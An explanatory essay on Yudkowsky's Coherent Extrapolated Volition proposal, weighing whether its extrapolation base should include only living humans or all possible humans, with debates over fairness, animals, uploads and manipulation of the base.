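# Whether Coherent Extrapolated Volition should include merely possible humans, and how "human" could be defined across the space of minds

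## What Coherent Extrapolated Volition is, and whose wishes it starts from

Coherent Extrapolated Volition (CEV) is a proposal for the goal people should give a superintelligence, an artificial intelligence (AI) far more capable than any human. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American researcher who works on the dangers of advanced AI, set it out in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). The machine would work out which wishes humankind would share if people knew more, thought faster and had developed further together, and then act on them. Yudkowsky offered this as an alternative to programming in a short list of moral principles. Such a list would make its writers' mistakes permanent, and an AI that followed it would disregard everything people care about that was missing from it.

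Coherent Extrapolated Volition has to start from somebody's wishes. Yudkowsky chose the people alive when the machine runs the calculation. Other writers have proposed wider sets, and the widest set of humans includes everyone who could ever exist, even those who never will.

### Extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky first explains the idea for a single person, Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes, A and B. Fred guesses box A and asks for it, but the person he asks knows that the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would satisfy his request but leave him with an empty box. Yudkowsky calls the request Fred's decision, and he uses the word "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B, because Fred would have chosen it if he had known where the diamond was. Extrapolating Fred's volition means modelling that better-informed Fred and finding out what he chooses.

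Harder questions take the model much further from the real Fred. Suppose Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, and the question is what a safe AI's program should contain. He would need years of schooling before he could answer, and slightly different histories could produce Freds with different answers. Yudkowsky called the unpredictability of the extrapolated answer "spread". "Muddle" is self-contradiction, as when someone would refuse a banana if he got one and complain if he did not. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the answer to the person as he is now. Yudkowsky called these measures ad hoc, and he warned against long distances in everyday life. If Fred has heard a friend's argument and still disagrees, the friend should accept his answer.

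Extrapolation changes more than factual beliefs. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred has decided to kill Steve, and says that Steve hurts other people and somebody has to stop him. Inspecting Fred's mind would show that he simply hates Steve. But Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. Extrapolating him in line with that hope produces a Fred who is horrified by the plan, so a standard he already holds overrules his decision.

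### From one person to humankind

The collective version applies the same changes to everyone, so that people know more, think faster and are more the people they wished they were. It also adds a condition that is not in the story of the boxes, that they "had grown up farther together". People form their views in company, and Yudkowsky thought that a model of what each person would conclude alone in a padded cell would be less accurate and would miss the social influences that make people kinder.

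People who had gone through all this might still disagree, so the machine needs a rule for turning many volitions into one course of action. Yudkowsky's rule is to look for coherence, which he defines as strong agreement between many extrapolated volitions, each clear and predictable on the point at issue, with no strong disagreement against it. Strength and clarity count as well as numbers, so a strong, clear preference among 10% of humanity might counter a weak, muddled one among 60%. *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, his later article for Arbital, a website that explained mathematics and AI alignment, gives a simple example. Nearly all humans, however far one extrapolates them, would want an AI not to turn them into paperclips, but they might never agree about the best pizza toppings. The machine should therefore prevent the first and leave the choice of toppings alone.

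A remark by Yudkowsky in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, the discussion site he founded, explains that "coherent" means the AI should act only on the parts of humanity's wishes that fit together. The word doesn't imply that all those wishes will fit together. Where people's wishes could settle on several different outcomes, the AI should keep the acceptable options open and not choose among them.

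The 2004 version also requires less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If there were an 80% probability that our distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive can follow, Yudkowsky thinks that would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. The method doesn't depend on perfect forecasts either. Being 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of the population would agree on some proposition might be enough. If humanity's wishes proved too chaotic for even that, the attempt should fail visibly and safely.

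### The initial dynamic

Yudkowsky calls any procedure that turns knowledge about people into an extrapolated volition a dynamic. The programmers write the initial dynamic, which he expected to replace itself. His reasons are that the programmers will probably get parts of it wrong, since they have to define "volition" precisely enough for a machine to compute, and that they have no better claim than anyone else to decide the matter for all time. So the machine would use their definition to work out which procedure humankind, once extrapolated, would want it to run. The answer could be a better method of extrapolation, a constitution, or no AI at all. If people's extrapolated wishes are against acting on extrapolated wishes, the system is replaced or shuts down in an orderly way.

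This may look circular, since a better definition of what people want seems to require already knowing what "better" means. Yudkowsky's answer is to proceed in rounds. People first ask what they would call wise if they knew more and thought faster, then use that answer in the next round. They can't start by asking what they would call wise if they were wiser, because that would require already knowing what wisdom is.

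The possibility of rewriting also explains why the first procedure is collective. A machine could instead grant each person's own extrapolated wish, but Yudkowsky objected that separate wishes could never revise the rules by which individuals affect one another, so any error in those rules would be permanent. A collective procedure could hand everything over to individuals by vote, but that change could not be reversed.

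Membership can be revised in the same way. The programmers would start from "humanity's billions as they exist today", and the extrapolated majority could then decide whether to extend citizenship to chimpanzees. The starting set still matters. Yudkowsky allowed that different initial definitions might lead to different stable end points, each best by its own standard, though he also thought they might all converge on much the same one.

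### The extrapolation base

The set of individuals whose wishes the procedure starts from has a name on Arbital, the extrapolation base. Membership gives a person's wishes a direct effect on the result. Those outside the base can still benefit, because those inside may care about them, as a living woman may care about grandchildren she does not yet have. The humans who might belong to the base fall into four groups:

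- Existing humans are alive when the procedure runs. An example is a man in an uncontacted tribe who has never heard of AI.
- Dead humans lived earlier. Yudkowsky's example is Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived of the nuclear chain reaction and died in 1964.
- Future humans are not yet alive but will be, such as a girl whose mother gives birth to her a century after the procedure runs.
- Merely possible humans could have existed, or could come to exist, but never do. One of them is the girl whom Szilard's mother would have had in 1898 if a different sperm had reached the egg.

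An all-possible base would include every human who could exist. It would contain all four groups, since everyone who lives, has lived or will live is also a possible human. Yudkowsky's base contains only existing humans. He counts among them very young children and any cryonics patients (people frozen after legal death in the hope of later revival) whom medicine could in fact revive.

The line between future and merely possible humans is less firm than the list suggests. A superintelligence that acted on humanity's wishes would affect who has children, when, and with whom, and so would help determine which possible people ever live. Yudkowsky noticed a related problem in 2004. CEV is supposed to look ahead to the future people will have, but its own output is one of the main forces shaping that future. He was still looking for an order of calculation that would avoid an infinite regress.

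Merely possible people appear in the 2004 paper as a fallback. Yudkowsky considered what the programmers should do if the extrapolated wishes of actual humanity turned out to be intolerable. He suggested that they might start again from an idealised generic human, or from an imaginary civilisation of genetically diverse individuals who all fall in what he called the "99% niceness bracket". He would have allowed them about three attempts, because programmers who kept changing the starting population until they liked the result would be choosing the result themselves.

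### Humans in the space of possible minds

A base that includes people who never exist needs a way to say which possible minds are human. Writers on the subject discuss this in terms of mind design space. LessWrong's *mind design space* defines the term as "the configuration space of possible minds". It is like a map with a place for every way of building a mind.

Yudkowsky described such a map in 2008. All humans fit into a tiny dot, because members of a sexually reproducing species cannot differ too much from one another. An ellipse around the dot contains transhuman minds, which may be much smarter than ours but would still be people in the sense we understand. A wider region contains posthuman minds, meaning anything a transhuman might grow into. The rest of the map contains minds in general, including possible AIs too strange to be called posthuman. Yudkowsky drew the map to discourage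 sweeping claims about what "all AIs" will do. He wrote that two AI designs might resemble each other less than a human resembles a petunia. Even if we consider only minds that can be specified in a trillion bits or fewer, a claim about all of them has two to the trillionth power chances to be false.

The map shows that the human region is small but gives no rule for finding its edge. In 2010 a LessWrong commenter suggested that CEV should apply uniformly to all possible humans, not only to those who happen to exist and have been shaped by a particular culture. The commenter added that defining humanity would then become very important. This leaves the proposal open to objection, because anyone who adopts it has to pick out the human minds from all possible minds. Another commenter's first instinct was to apply CEV only to existing humans, though without a strong argument for doing so.

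### Present standing

CEV has never been a finished design. Yudkowsky called his essay "already obsolete" in the text itself, two days after writing it. He was objecting to only part of the essay, though readers have sometimes taken the remark as a verdict on the whole idea. He had mixed up two purposes, describing a first procedure and describing a pleasant world to live in, and he now thought that his rules about how much agreement an action needs belonged mainly to the second. Including those rules in the initial dynamic could make it too hard for humanity to replace the programmers' first attempt with something much better. He kept the definition of CEV but admitted that he might scrap the whole thing in 2005.

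He kept CEV as a goal but postponed it. On Arbital he describes it as the ideal use of a superintelligence for people who are extremely confident that they can align one with a complicated target, and as far too difficult for a first attempt. He argues that the first advanced AI should carry out limited tasks, and that CEV might then be a goal that everyone on the project could accept for their second AI.

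In 2023 Yudkowsky added a more pessimistic note to the page about one way of combining people's volitions, which borrows from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Everyone bargains, and each participant's bargaining position depends on what would happen if a lottery made one of them dictator. Thomas Cederborg, a critic of CEV, had pointed out a serious problem with this method. Suppose that 1% of people sincerely want a hell for everyone else, and that this hell is 100 times as bad as the best outcome is good. The lottery is then worth at most 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01 to the other 99%. This is slightly worse than nothing, so the 1% can demand control of the entire future in exchange for doing no harm. Yudkowsky agreed that this rules the method out. He added that CEV was probably a bad thing for humans of ordinary intelligence to try, even with a long time to deliberate.

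He returned to the subject with Nate Soares in *Aligned to whom?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They call CEV "our own stab" at the question of whose values an AI should serve, but they consider the question mostly a distraction for now, since nobody can yet put any particular goal into an AI. Once that becomes possible, they recommend extrapolating the volition of all living humans. They see this as the obvious default that people who disagree about much else could settle on, though they don't claim it is ideal.

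The term is now also used more loosely for the idealised wishes of a single person. In April 2026 the LessWrong writer habryka argued in *Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad* that most humans, dictators included, would want a world full of flourishing people if they could reflect at length and had no power to defend. Several commenters disagreed, and one considered such an outcome worse than human extinction. Holly Elmore, who directs the campaign group PauseAI US, criticised the collective version in an autumn 2026 debate, *Holly Elmore Picks a FIGHT With Eliezer Yudkowsky!?*. She told the host, Liron Shapira, that Yudkowsky had not properly allowed for humanity's consent. Shapira thought CEV already included enough consent. The 2004 proposal counts every living person's extrapolated wishes but provides for no public vote before the machine starts.

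## The case for starting from existing humans only

In 2004, Yudkowsky proposed starting from everyone alive when the AI runs. He wanted to keep the AI's programmers from deciding humanity's future and to avoid giving anyone alive a reason to fight over the initial procedure.

Yudkowsky tested the idea by asking what advice strangers could give each other. In one case, a man called Dennis thinks he should own the world. Yudkowsky asks everyone else how a programmer should treat such claims, but deletes each adviser's own name from the advice before reading it. Advisers who can't nominate themselves have no reason to favor Dennis. In a harder case, competent members of al-Qaeda are building a superintelligence and sincerely fear making a mistake. They ask themselves what they would tell an atheist programmer in the same position. They would like him to consult only Muslims, but they know he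 would refuse, so they would tell him to include the whole world, and he would give them the same advice.

This favours a wide base among people who can trade advice. It gives neither side a reason to ask for merely possible humans to be included, unless that side expects them to agree with it. The terrorists Yudkowsky imagines might hope for this, since they worry that only a quarter of the world is Muslim.

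He also gave a reason to put the living ahead of their descendants, even though the future might hold trillions of lives or far more, compared with the six billion people alive in 2004. Those six billion carry what he called the "seed complexity", and he believed that at least some of the key decisions were rightfully theirs. Later generations could rethink those decisions, and the living would create or become the people who did so.

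### Three replies to a wider base

On Arbital, Yudkowsky answers people who would add mammals, intelligent beings elsewhere in the universe, or the dead by pointing out that CEV's output can widen the base later. If humans ought to count the wishes of animals, extrapolated humans will predictably recognize this and count them. If the idea is a mistake, building it in from the start could make it permanent. In 2004, he had left chimpanzees to a later round for a similar reason. Somebody has to define an individual before a machine can count one, and a collective procedure lets the programmers begin with a provisional definition.

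He adds that if extrapolated humans would decline to include mammals, including them was never right. This claim depends on his theory of ethics, in which a person who calls something right means what their own extrapolated volition would endorse. Readers who reject the theory can still accept the rest of the reply. Even if they accept it, the theory ties rightness only to their own extrapolated wishes, which might differ from the majority's.

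Another reply is that animals or intelligent beings elsewhere, if included, might want things that humans would find abhorrent. Extrapolated animals might outvote humans and choose a world in which they rule over other, suffering animals. Intelligent beings elsewhere might have wishes as alien as those of an ichneumon wasp, whose young eat caterpillars alive. People can care about an animal's welfare without giving it a share of control.

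The remaining reply is about politics. Suppose a vegan wants the AI to protect animals and most people do not care. Yudkowsky thinks it fair that she should use some of her own influence on this, because the programmers have no particular reason to favour her over anyone else. He expects her to need little of it, since few people would gain much from hurting animals once a superintelligence exists, and a small group that strongly objects should be able to prevent it. Animals do not sponsor the project and can't get angry at the people running it, so they fall outside what Yudkowsky considers the Schelling point, which is to extrapolate everyone alive. A Schelling point is an option that people settle on without negotiating because it stands out to all of them.

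He wants such an option because people can agree on a procedure while disagreeing about its result. He imagines two physicists who disagree about the mass of the electron. One puts it at 9.1 × 10⁻²⁸ grams and the other at 9.1 × 10⁻³⁴. Neither would let the other program a figure into an AI, and a compromise figure would satisfy nobody, but both could accept a machine that works out the answer from the evidence. Similarly, Alice has little hope of persuading Carol, Dennis and Evelyn that the AI should follow her extrapolated wishes rather than Bob's. She would have to convince them that her wishes are closer to theirs than Bob's are, and by then they may as well include everybody.

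The dead are harder to exclude. Yudkowsky admits that their wishes are less likely to be alien than those of any other candidates. Some of them also contributed to the project, such as I. J. Good, a mathematician who wrote about superintelligent machines in the 1960s. He leaves the dead out because "the people who are still alive" is a simple group that includes everyone in the current political process. The living could later vote to include Leo Szilard, for example, if they thought it fair, and he could not object if they didn't.

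### The replies applied to people who never exist

Yudkowsky did not apply these replies to merely possible humans. The worry about alien wishes is weak in their case. The sister Szilard might have had in 1898 would have grown up in the same family, and nothing suggests that her wishes would have been stranger than his. A base of all possible humans would also include people from cultures that never arose, and a careless definition of "human" might let in minds that are not human. These are reasons to choose definitions and weights carefully, but not to exclude Szilard's sister.

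A base of existing humans could be widened later, since extrapolated living people could tell the machine to model possible humans and count their wishes. But starting narrow is the cautious choice only if adding members later is easier than removing them, which is less clear than it looks. CEV can rewrite its own rules, so a base of all possible humans could in principle return control to the living. Either change would need the consent of those already included. The living would be a tiny minority in the wider base, so they bear the greater risk if the procedure starts wide, while everyone left out bears it if the procedure starts narrow.

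The political reply excludes merely possible humans most firmly. They can't build, fund or obstruct an AI, or complain afterwards. Living philosophers can complain for them, but they are already in the base and can use their own influence on the cause, as the vegan does. People would also find it hard to settle on a base of all possible humans without negotiating, because they would first have to agree on who counts as human and how much weight each possible person gets.

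### Living people who have no power

If the power to object were the only test, the base would shrink a long way. A baby can't withdraw support from an AI project, and neither can a member of an uncontacted tribe or a cryonics patient. On Arbital, Yudkowsky includes them all and gives four reasons:

- Ignoring the wishes of powerless living people seems much more like being a jerk than ignoring those of powerless dead people.
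- They will be present in the future that the AI shapes.
- Their relatives might take offence if the programmers left them out.
- Including them keeps the boundary simple.

None of these reasons clearly applies to merely possible humans. By definition, they will not be present in the future, and they have no families to take offence. The phrase "all possible humans" is short, but nobody can yet say where the group's boundary lies. Yudkowsky's remark about jerks compares the living with the dead, and does not settle whether anyone can be a jerk to a person who never exists.

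But his second reason also applies to future humans. A girl born a century after the machine starts will live in the future it has shaped, yet his initial base excludes her. The difference may be that nobody can identify her in advance, because the machine's actions will affect who is born. That practical difficulty doesn't show that she has less of a claim than a baby born the day before the machine starts.

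Yudkowsky noted in 2004 that a six-month-old's plan to become an adult human comes from her genes and her parents, not from her own mind. A machine that extrapolated her mind alone might produce a kind of super-infant with no wish to grow up. To get an adult's wishes from her, the machine has to model an upbringing she has not yet had, and she may never become that adult. Extrapolating only existing humans therefore still draws on people who are, for now, merely possible.

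### Why not a narrower base?

Two of the replies on Arbital would also justify extrapolating only the AI's builders, which Yudkowsky does not want. The builders could say that their own extrapolated wishes will bring in everyone else if that is right, and that other people's extrapolated wishes might contain some horror. Yudkowsky sees this and relies on the political reply to rule it out. Other people can support the project, let it proceed or turn against it, so they expect to have a say. This gives the builders a reason to include everyone else alive, but no reason to include people who can never support or oppose them.

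This argument is weaker against builders who can finish in secret, because they need nobody's permission. Only their sense of fairness would lead them to share control. Yudkowsky also appeals to fairness. He imagines people asking what the least jerkish thing to do with a superintelligence would be, and he thinks extrapolating only your friends' volition would mean being a jerk to everyone else.

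Others would choose the members by merit. One essay proposed the winners of the Nobel Prizes, except the Peace Prize. Its author expected that a few people's brains would be much easier to record than billions, that such a similar group would disagree less, and that the laureates would be kinder after extrapolation than humanity at large. Critics replied that the prizes reward great science, which may have little to do with good character. One suggested drawing the members by lottery, which would also reduce the number of brains to record, without favouring anyone.

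Yudkowsky answered a similar proposal in 2004. He argued that programmers who pick out the wise and kind by their own standards are taking over the world by proxy. He also argued that if the best people were not good enough, the machine would have to extrapolate them further. If extrapolation can improve them, he saw no reason not to apply it to everyone.

Leaving out the worst people runs into the same trouble. A LessWrong commenter on *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* considered excluding fanatics whose wishes would ruin the future for others, but objected on practical grounds that each exclusion makes it harder for people to agree on what the AI should aim for.

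### Rival candidates for the obvious choice

A reader commenting on the Arbital page disputes that everyone alive is a strong Schelling point. The reader imagines five people arguing. Alice wants equal weight for every living person, while Bob wants it for every creature that a machine could plausibly extrapolate. Carol, who is rich, prefers to weight people by their present influence. Dennis would include all humans who have ever lived. Evelyn, who has many children, would give weight to the people "who would have existed in future generations". Her group comes closest to merely possible humans, since the AI's arrival may prevent some of those people from being born. The reader thinks none of the five proposals stands out enough to end the argument.

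In the same comment, the reader questions whether equality would keep the peace. If the aim is to avoid conflict, the natural method is to give each person enough influence that they have no reason to defect. Equal votes would take away most of the influence that researchers, investors and regulators now have. The reader accepts that a superintelligence could create enough wealth that people who just want happy, normal lives would have no need to fight. But many people also care about what happens in the rest of the world, and their wishes compete for the same resources. The reply to the comment refers to sections newly added to the page, one of which covers whom to include.

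A defender of CEV went further in 2025 and argued that the base identifies the people who must cooperate to get an AI built that cares about what they value, not everyone who matters morally. On this view, each person would ideally like the AI to follow their values alone, and those values already include any concern they have for animals or strangers. Nobody needs to strike a deal with an animal, so animals don't need to be in the base. The same reasoning excludes merely possible humans.

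A critic answered that real bargaining would favour the powerful. Heads of state and employees of AI companies would get far more than an equal share, and the critic knew of no bargain that had ever counted everyone in the world equally. The defender thought that the need to check the AI's instructions would lead people to favour simple principles, and that haggling over complicated shares would tempt each side to race to get the AI first. Another participant thought the strength of the powerful was the reason to insist on equality. If longtermists refuse to join without future people and ancestor worshippers refuse to join without the dead, there is no agreement and the powerful get what they want.

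Yudkowsky argues partly from cooperation and partly from fairness. Nobody needs an uncontacted tribe's cooperation to build an AI, but he includes the tribe because leaving it out would be unfair. If fairness matters, people can ask why it should apply only to the living. One participant in the 2025 discussion compared a humans-only base to a base of only Americans, who are expected to care about foreigners. The defender preferred to leave such questions until people were much wiser, but others feared that it might then be too late.

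### Whether the living would let others in

The 2004 paper supports that fear. Yudkowsky considered the possibility that only 20% of people care about being nice, even after extrapolation. The selfish 80% would not vote to harm themselves, but they might pass a rule that let anyone with computing power do anything with it, including creating innocent conscious beings and torturing them. The rule would not harm the majority, and the victims would have no say because they would not exist at the time of the vote. The 80% might also vote to disenfranchise the 20%, or to make sure the 20% grew up selfish too.

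Yudkowsky called this a real possibility but refused to rule it out in the code. He argued that adding rules would introduce more errors, and that a programmer who fixed the result in advance would be taking the decision away from humanity. He expected that if he wrote down ten inalienable rights, he would get at least three wrong. He would let the programmers refuse to start the machine. He also considered appointing a Last Judge, who would look at the predicted outcome and could answer only yes or no.

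A majority that might expel its own members can't be relied on to protect people who have never been members. Suppose the 8 billion people now alive consider admitting 792 billion possible humans with equal votes. The living would go from holding all the votes to holding 1%. Admitting the newcomers would change nothing if they wanted the same things as the living, but otherwise the living would lose control of the outcome. The living therefore have the most reason to refuse when the choice of base matters, and only a strong commitment to fairness would lead them to accept. Starting with all possible humans would also be hard to reverse, because living people who regretted it would have only 1% of the votes in this example.

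The rules about agreement also affect who is included. If opposition counted for more than support, as Yudkowsky first proposed, a determined minority could block the admission of outsiders. Dropping that rule from the first procedure, as he soon preferred, makes it easier for a generous majority to admit outsiders, but also for a selfish majority to expel people already included.

On Arbital, he takes up a case in which 90% of people are selfish at the core, and proposes a check by those who contributed to the project:

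1. The machine extrapolates everyone on Earth, ignoring any worries they would have about the coming check.
2. It extrapolates the contributors, weighted by how much they contributed, and asks them whether the result for everyone is too horrible to allow. They can approve or reject it but can't amend it.
3. If they approve, the machine acts on everyone's wishes.
4. If they reject it, the machine starts again from all existing humans. This time it discards any extrapolated decision process that would disregard other people's wishes and welfare if it had unchecked power.
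5. The contributors vote on the new result. If they reject that as well, the AI shuts down safely.

Yudkowsky sees poetic justice in the fourth step, because someone who thinks it acceptable to act without regard for others can't consistently complain when others treat him the same way. The check could save the tortured beings in his 2004 example if the contributors cared about them. It would help merely possible humans only if the contributors found a future chosen by the living alone too horrible to allow, which seems unlikely.

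### Starting from all sentient beings

In *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, the independent researcher Adrià Moret argues that it is too risky to make everyone else depend on the goodwill of those whose volition is extrapolated. His Sentientist Coherent Extrapolated Volition would do what all present and future sentient beings would agree they wanted if they could think for much longer in better conditions. Sentient beings, meaning those that can have good or bad experiences, include many animals and perhaps future digital minds.

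Moret compares ordinary CEV with two invented versions, one that extrapolates only the chief executive of the laboratory that builds the first superintelligence and one that extrapolates only men. After long reflection, the executive might want to treat everyone else's interests as equal to his own, but he might not, so we would still reject his version if ordinary CEV were available. Moret thinks animals have even worse prospects under ordinary CEV than the excluded people would have under these versions, since people tend to care less about beings unlike themselves and have already built factory farms. He also worries that digital minds may be easy to copy, so a civilisation that neglected them could cause suffering on an astronomical scale, perhaps without noticing.

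He responds to Yudkowsky that if the base included predators with violent wishes, it would also include their victims, whose wish to escape unbearable suffering is probably the strongest that any sentient being can have. He also argues that simplicity alone doesn't justify a small base, since a base of one person would be simpler still. Nor does he trust intuitions about what is unfair, because an earlier society that relied on its own would have left out many powerless humans.

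That last answer shows how unreliable our sense of fairness can be, but it doesn't get people to agree. Moret accepts that people who strongly prefer ordinary CEV might react against his version, and that the backlash could leave animals worse off than before. He also worries about near misses, such as an AI that values digital minds and creates huge numbers of them, but fails to detect that they are suffering. He concludes that there are very strong reasons for his proposal if it could be carried out successfully, but it is unclear whether anyone should try it.

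Moret's proposal also handles future beings differently from Yudkowsky's. At each moment, the machine acts on the extrapolated wishes of all sentient beings that exist then, adding new ones as they come into existence. Moret rejects counting in advance everyone an action would create, because the machine could then create minds that are easy to satisfy. Those already included would decide who comes to exist, knowing that the newcomers will have a say.

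Moret limits his base to present and future beings that the AI's actions can affect. This would include a girl born a century from now but exclude the sister Szilard never had. Moret's comparison with a men-only base does not extend to the sister, because a woman left out of that base could end up in a world that neglects her, while Szilard's sister will never live in any world.

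## The case for starting from all possible humans

A base made up of living people changes from day to day. People are born and die, and infections and books can change what they want. Anyone who knows when the machine will run can also try to change who is alive by then or what they want. The idea of starting from every possible human came out of two LessWrong discussions of this problem in 2010.

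### Parasites and persuasive books

One discussion began with an interview in which the neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky discusses Toxoplasma, a common parasite that can settle in the human brain. A commenter asked what it would mean for CEV if parasites influence people's desires. Another saw no special problem, because past experience and brain chemistry also influence desires, and a parasite that affects what you want is part of what makes you who you are.

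That answer is harder to accept if somebody spreads the parasite on purpose. In the next example, a villain called Dr. Evil releases a parasite that rewires everyone's brain to his own design. Should the machine extrapolate people as they are, or as they would be after a cure? A cure at least makes sense here, because we know roughly what an uninfected brain is like. Someone then replaced the parasite with a book or film that has the same effect. In that case there is no uninfluenced state to restore, because every culture influences its members, and people who had never read Dr. Evil's book would have absorbed their ideas from other books.

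This is why one commenter suggested applying CEV to the "identity-space of all possible humans". Dr. Evil could infect every living person without changing which humans are possible, so CEV would still draw on uninfected people and people from cultures in which nobody wrote his book.

Others preferred to accept the problem. The commenter whose first instinct was to include only existing humans could find no principled reason to accept wishes formed by books but reject wishes formed by parasites, and so treated a rewired brain as just another kind of human brain. Another commenter, arguing that no procedure can give good results from bad inputs, pointed out that Dr. Evil could also kill every other living thing, and asked whether CEV should then look for the wishes of the resurrected. But the example also counts against including only living people, because Dr. Evil could then increase his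 own share by killing his opponents before the machine starts. He would gain nothing by this if CEV included his victims.

### A trillion copies of one man

The other discussion followed a short story on LessWrong, set in 2045. Dr. Evil is losing a race to build the first superintelligence, and his rivals will start CEV in a week. He can scan a brain and run it as software, though too slowly to catch up. But CEV gives every human equal weight, and he assumes that an upload (a person scanned and run this way) counts as human. If he made a trillion uploads of himself, everyone else would have less than 1% of the total weight.

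He has room for only a few hundred uploads, so he turns to compression. A trillion identical files take up little more space than one, because the computer stores their shared contents only once. He worries that the machine might count identical copies as a single person, so he gives each copy a different experience before adding it to the archive. The copies are still almost identical, so the whole trillion fits.

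If 8 billion other people are alive, 300 uploads of himself would give Dr. Evil about one vote in 27 million, while a trillion would give him about 99.2% of the votes. CEV's power to rewrite its own rules wouldn't help, because his copies would control the rewriting too. The Last Judge, whom Yudkowsky considered appointing to check the predicted outcome, could refuse to let the machine start but couldn't correct the vote count.

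The technology in the story is speculative, but researchers have considered its consequences. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Carl Shulman expects that people could copy brain emulations cheaply and that the copies would then diverge. A LessWrong commenter argued that emulations with unrepresentative values could quickly become a majority once the hardware was cheap.

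Several readers thought the attack would fail. One expected an extrapolated Dr. Evil to give up his evil intentions and perhaps even reverse the fraud. Another reader replied that a safe design has to allow for a man who is still evil after long reflection. Another objection was that each copy would want to be the ruler, so the copies' wishes would cancel out and the coherent wishes of the other 1% would prevail. That may be true if the man wants power for himself, but not if he is a fanatic who wants everyone on Earth to follow his religion, because a trillion copies of him would all want the same thing.

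One reader accepted the result and called it "a bug in the universe". On this view, if most conscious beings really are copies of Dr. Evil, then what he wants matters a great deal. The story's author saw the result as evidence against two principles that CEV seemed to share with preference utilitarianism, the view that we should satisfy people's preferences as far as possible. The first is to give people what they want, whatever you think is good for them, and the second is to give each person equal weight. Critics answered that CEV is a way of finding an ethical theory and need not assume preference utilitarianism. But the initial dynamic still has to count people somehow before it can find a theory.

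### Copies made in good faith

A commenter on the story described a scientist who has never heard of CEV and copies himself into trillions of branches, each examining a different hypothesis. He plans to merge or discard the branches when one finds the answer, but CEV starts while he is still working on the problem. A rule against fraud wouldn't apply to him because he isn't trying to cheat, and it is unclear whether his branches are one person or trillions. Another participant expected people to fork and merge routinely, with the copies sharing computer memory until one of them changes something. In that case, there may be no definite moment when one person becomes two.

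The same commenter mentioned slower, more familiar influences on who is alive and what people want, such as turns of history, cultures that encourage high birth rates, and the technologies and ideas that are popular when CEV starts. So the commenter asked why CEV should operate on the humans who exist rather than those who could exist, but conceded that using possible humans would bring CEV closer to being impossible to compute. The story's author replied that nobody knew how to pick out all human minds from the space of possible minds.

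Another reader's argument helps explain why a wider base would defeat the attack. The archived copies are barely distinct people, since each is Dr. Evil with one extra experience and would need computing time to become anyone else. If the machine gives them votes because of the people they could become, it should do the same for everybody. Suppose each of 8 billion people, including Dr. Evil, could have had any of a trillion different experiences last week. That makes 8 × 10²¹ possible variants, of which 10¹² are his, so his share is one in 8 billion, the same as before he made any copies.

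A base of all possible humans includes more than variants of living people. Suppose its designers sort possible humans into kinds and give Dr. Evil's kind one millionth of the total weight. That share stays the same whether he makes no copies or a trillion, because every copy was already possible. The machine also doesn't need to decide how many people the scientist has become. The commenter who proposed the wider base wondered if CEV already worked this way, with living people as a sample of all possible humans. But Dr. Evil's copies would fill almost the entire sample, so preventing him from gaining weight by copying himself requires weights that don't depend on who is alive.

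### Cheaper remedies

The machine could instead extrapolate only the people alive at some earlier date, such as 2000, before anyone could make uploads. A commenter who raised this option asked why it would be fair to favour the groups that had the most children between 1900 and 2000. Choosing 1900 would favour the groups that had grown most before then. Dr. Evil's numbers grow far faster than those groups did, but it isn't obvious why only the groups' gains would be legitimate. A cut-off date would also exclude everyone born since, unless the machine admitted them in a later round.

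Another remedy is to give one share to each original person and none to copies. One commenter wanted to start only with people conceived without technology, which would exclude those born through in vitro fertilisation. The commenter expected this to do little harm, because the first round of CEV would let the others in. Someone suggested in reply that it was enough to have grown in a human womb, though artificial wombs could make even that rule politically awkward.

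The machine could also let copies vote but make them split one share. A more general version would weight each mind by how much it differs from minds already scanned, so that a trillion Dr. Evils would count for slightly more than one person. But this would also skew everyone else's influence. A commenter compared it to an election with one vote per party, in which a tiny fringe group has nearly as much influence as the Democrats. Splitting a share also becomes harder to defend as copies diverge, because after a century of separate lives they might differ as much as siblings, who each get a full share.

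Others suggested weighting people by the computing time they use or will use. Archived copies that never run would then count for almost nothing, but anyone who could afford more hardware would gain influence. Weighting by projected use is also partly circular, since the machine's decisions would affect who gets computing time.

The main remedies protect against different things:

| Threat | Cut-off date | One share per original person | One share divided among copies | Fixed weights for all possible humans |
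|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies, whether made to cheat or for work | Stops those made after the date | Stops it | Stops it while they remain similar | Stops it |
| Higher birth rates in some groups | Stops the effect of later births | No protection | No protection | Stops it |
| A parasite or book that changes the living | Works if the machine can reconstruct earlier minds | No protection | No protection | Keeps the weights unchanged |
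| Killing opponents | Works if the machine can reconstruct the dead | No protection | No protection | Stops it |

Copying alone is therefore a poor reason to include people who never exist, because a rule for dividing shares among copies would be much easier to write than a definition of every possible human. Including possible people has a clearer advantage when somebody changes what living people want, or kills them, since a rule about copies doesn't address either problem.

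Fixed weights limit the effect of manipulation, but the base still includes everyone whom any possible parasite or propagandist could have changed, and badly chosen weights could give these people most of the influence. The machine would also have to learn what humans are like from the available evidence. If Dr. Evil had already rewired everyone alive, it would need old records or a very good understanding of biology to model anyone else. His book might also have influenced the programmers who choose the weights.

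### Whether extrapolation would undo manipulation

CEV already has some protection against Dr. Evil, because it doesn't simply act on people's present wishes. If his book relies on lies, people who knew more would recognize them. Yudkowsky also wanted the machine to check whether Fred would want a desire to count before using it to work out what he wants. A woman who learned that a parasite had given her a craving for obedience might disown the craving, much as Fred disowns his hatred of Steve.

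Extrapolation also includes the effects people have on one another, but Yudkowsky allowed for some of these to be left out. People, once extrapolated, might judge that some ways of spreading ideas are not worth modelling, and he saw no need for the machine to search for the most appealing trash-talk television show. A book that spreads only by exploiting a weakness in its readers could be excluded for the same reason, provided they would object to this.

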